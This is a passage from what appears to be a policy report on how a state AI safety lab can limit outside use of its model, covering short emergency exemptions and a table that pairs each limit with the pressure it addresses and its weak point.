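Rigid limits can do harm when officials suddenly need the model. If a lab had needed 90 days' notice to admit outside users during the American export ban of June 2026, hospitals and network defenders would have had to wait until 72 days after the ban ended, too late for the access to help them.

The Energy Department's federal order exempts emergencies involving the protection of life, and officials can ask for wider exemptions in a national emergency. A safety lab's rules could let a minister lift the cap immediately if the minister publishes a reason within a week and the exemption ends after 30 days unless legislators extend it. Thirty days would have covered the whole June ban. The emergency accounts would close when the exemption ended, even if the tool was popular.

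Even with an exemption, however, the lab would not be prepared to serve as a fallback. A government that expects such emergencies should have a separate operator ready.

### Which limit for which pressure?

A government starting with only two limits should probably choose the cap on outside users and the separate delivery body. The cap is easy to check, and the delivery body gives officials another place to take their requests. The other limits matter more once a lab has a model that outsiders want.

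| Limit | Pressure it addresses | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose and ban on competing with firms | A lab's wish for a bigger budget or wider role | Work for the sponsor's own staff |
| Tests for outside work | The search for new sponsors when funding is in doubt | Officials who let the lab mark its own work |
| Purpose in statute | Ministers who add tasks by announcement | Vague wording, or a clause that lets ministers widen it |
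| Cap on outside users and computing | Demand from officials | Shared accounts that hide the real number of users |
| End date for pilots | Users who don't want to give up a tool | Extensions without results |
| Protected research hours and chips | A service that takes staff and computing from research | Overheads, and chips that are free only at night |
| Fixed grant with no user targets | Rewards for what is easy to count | Informal praise from ministers |
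| Separate delivery body with an agreed handover | Demand from officials, and calls for a sovereign fallback | A delivery body without enough money or skill |
| Independent board | Small steps that nobody decides on | Advice that ministers can ignore |
| Short emergency exemption | Sudden loss of foreign models | Repeated extensions |
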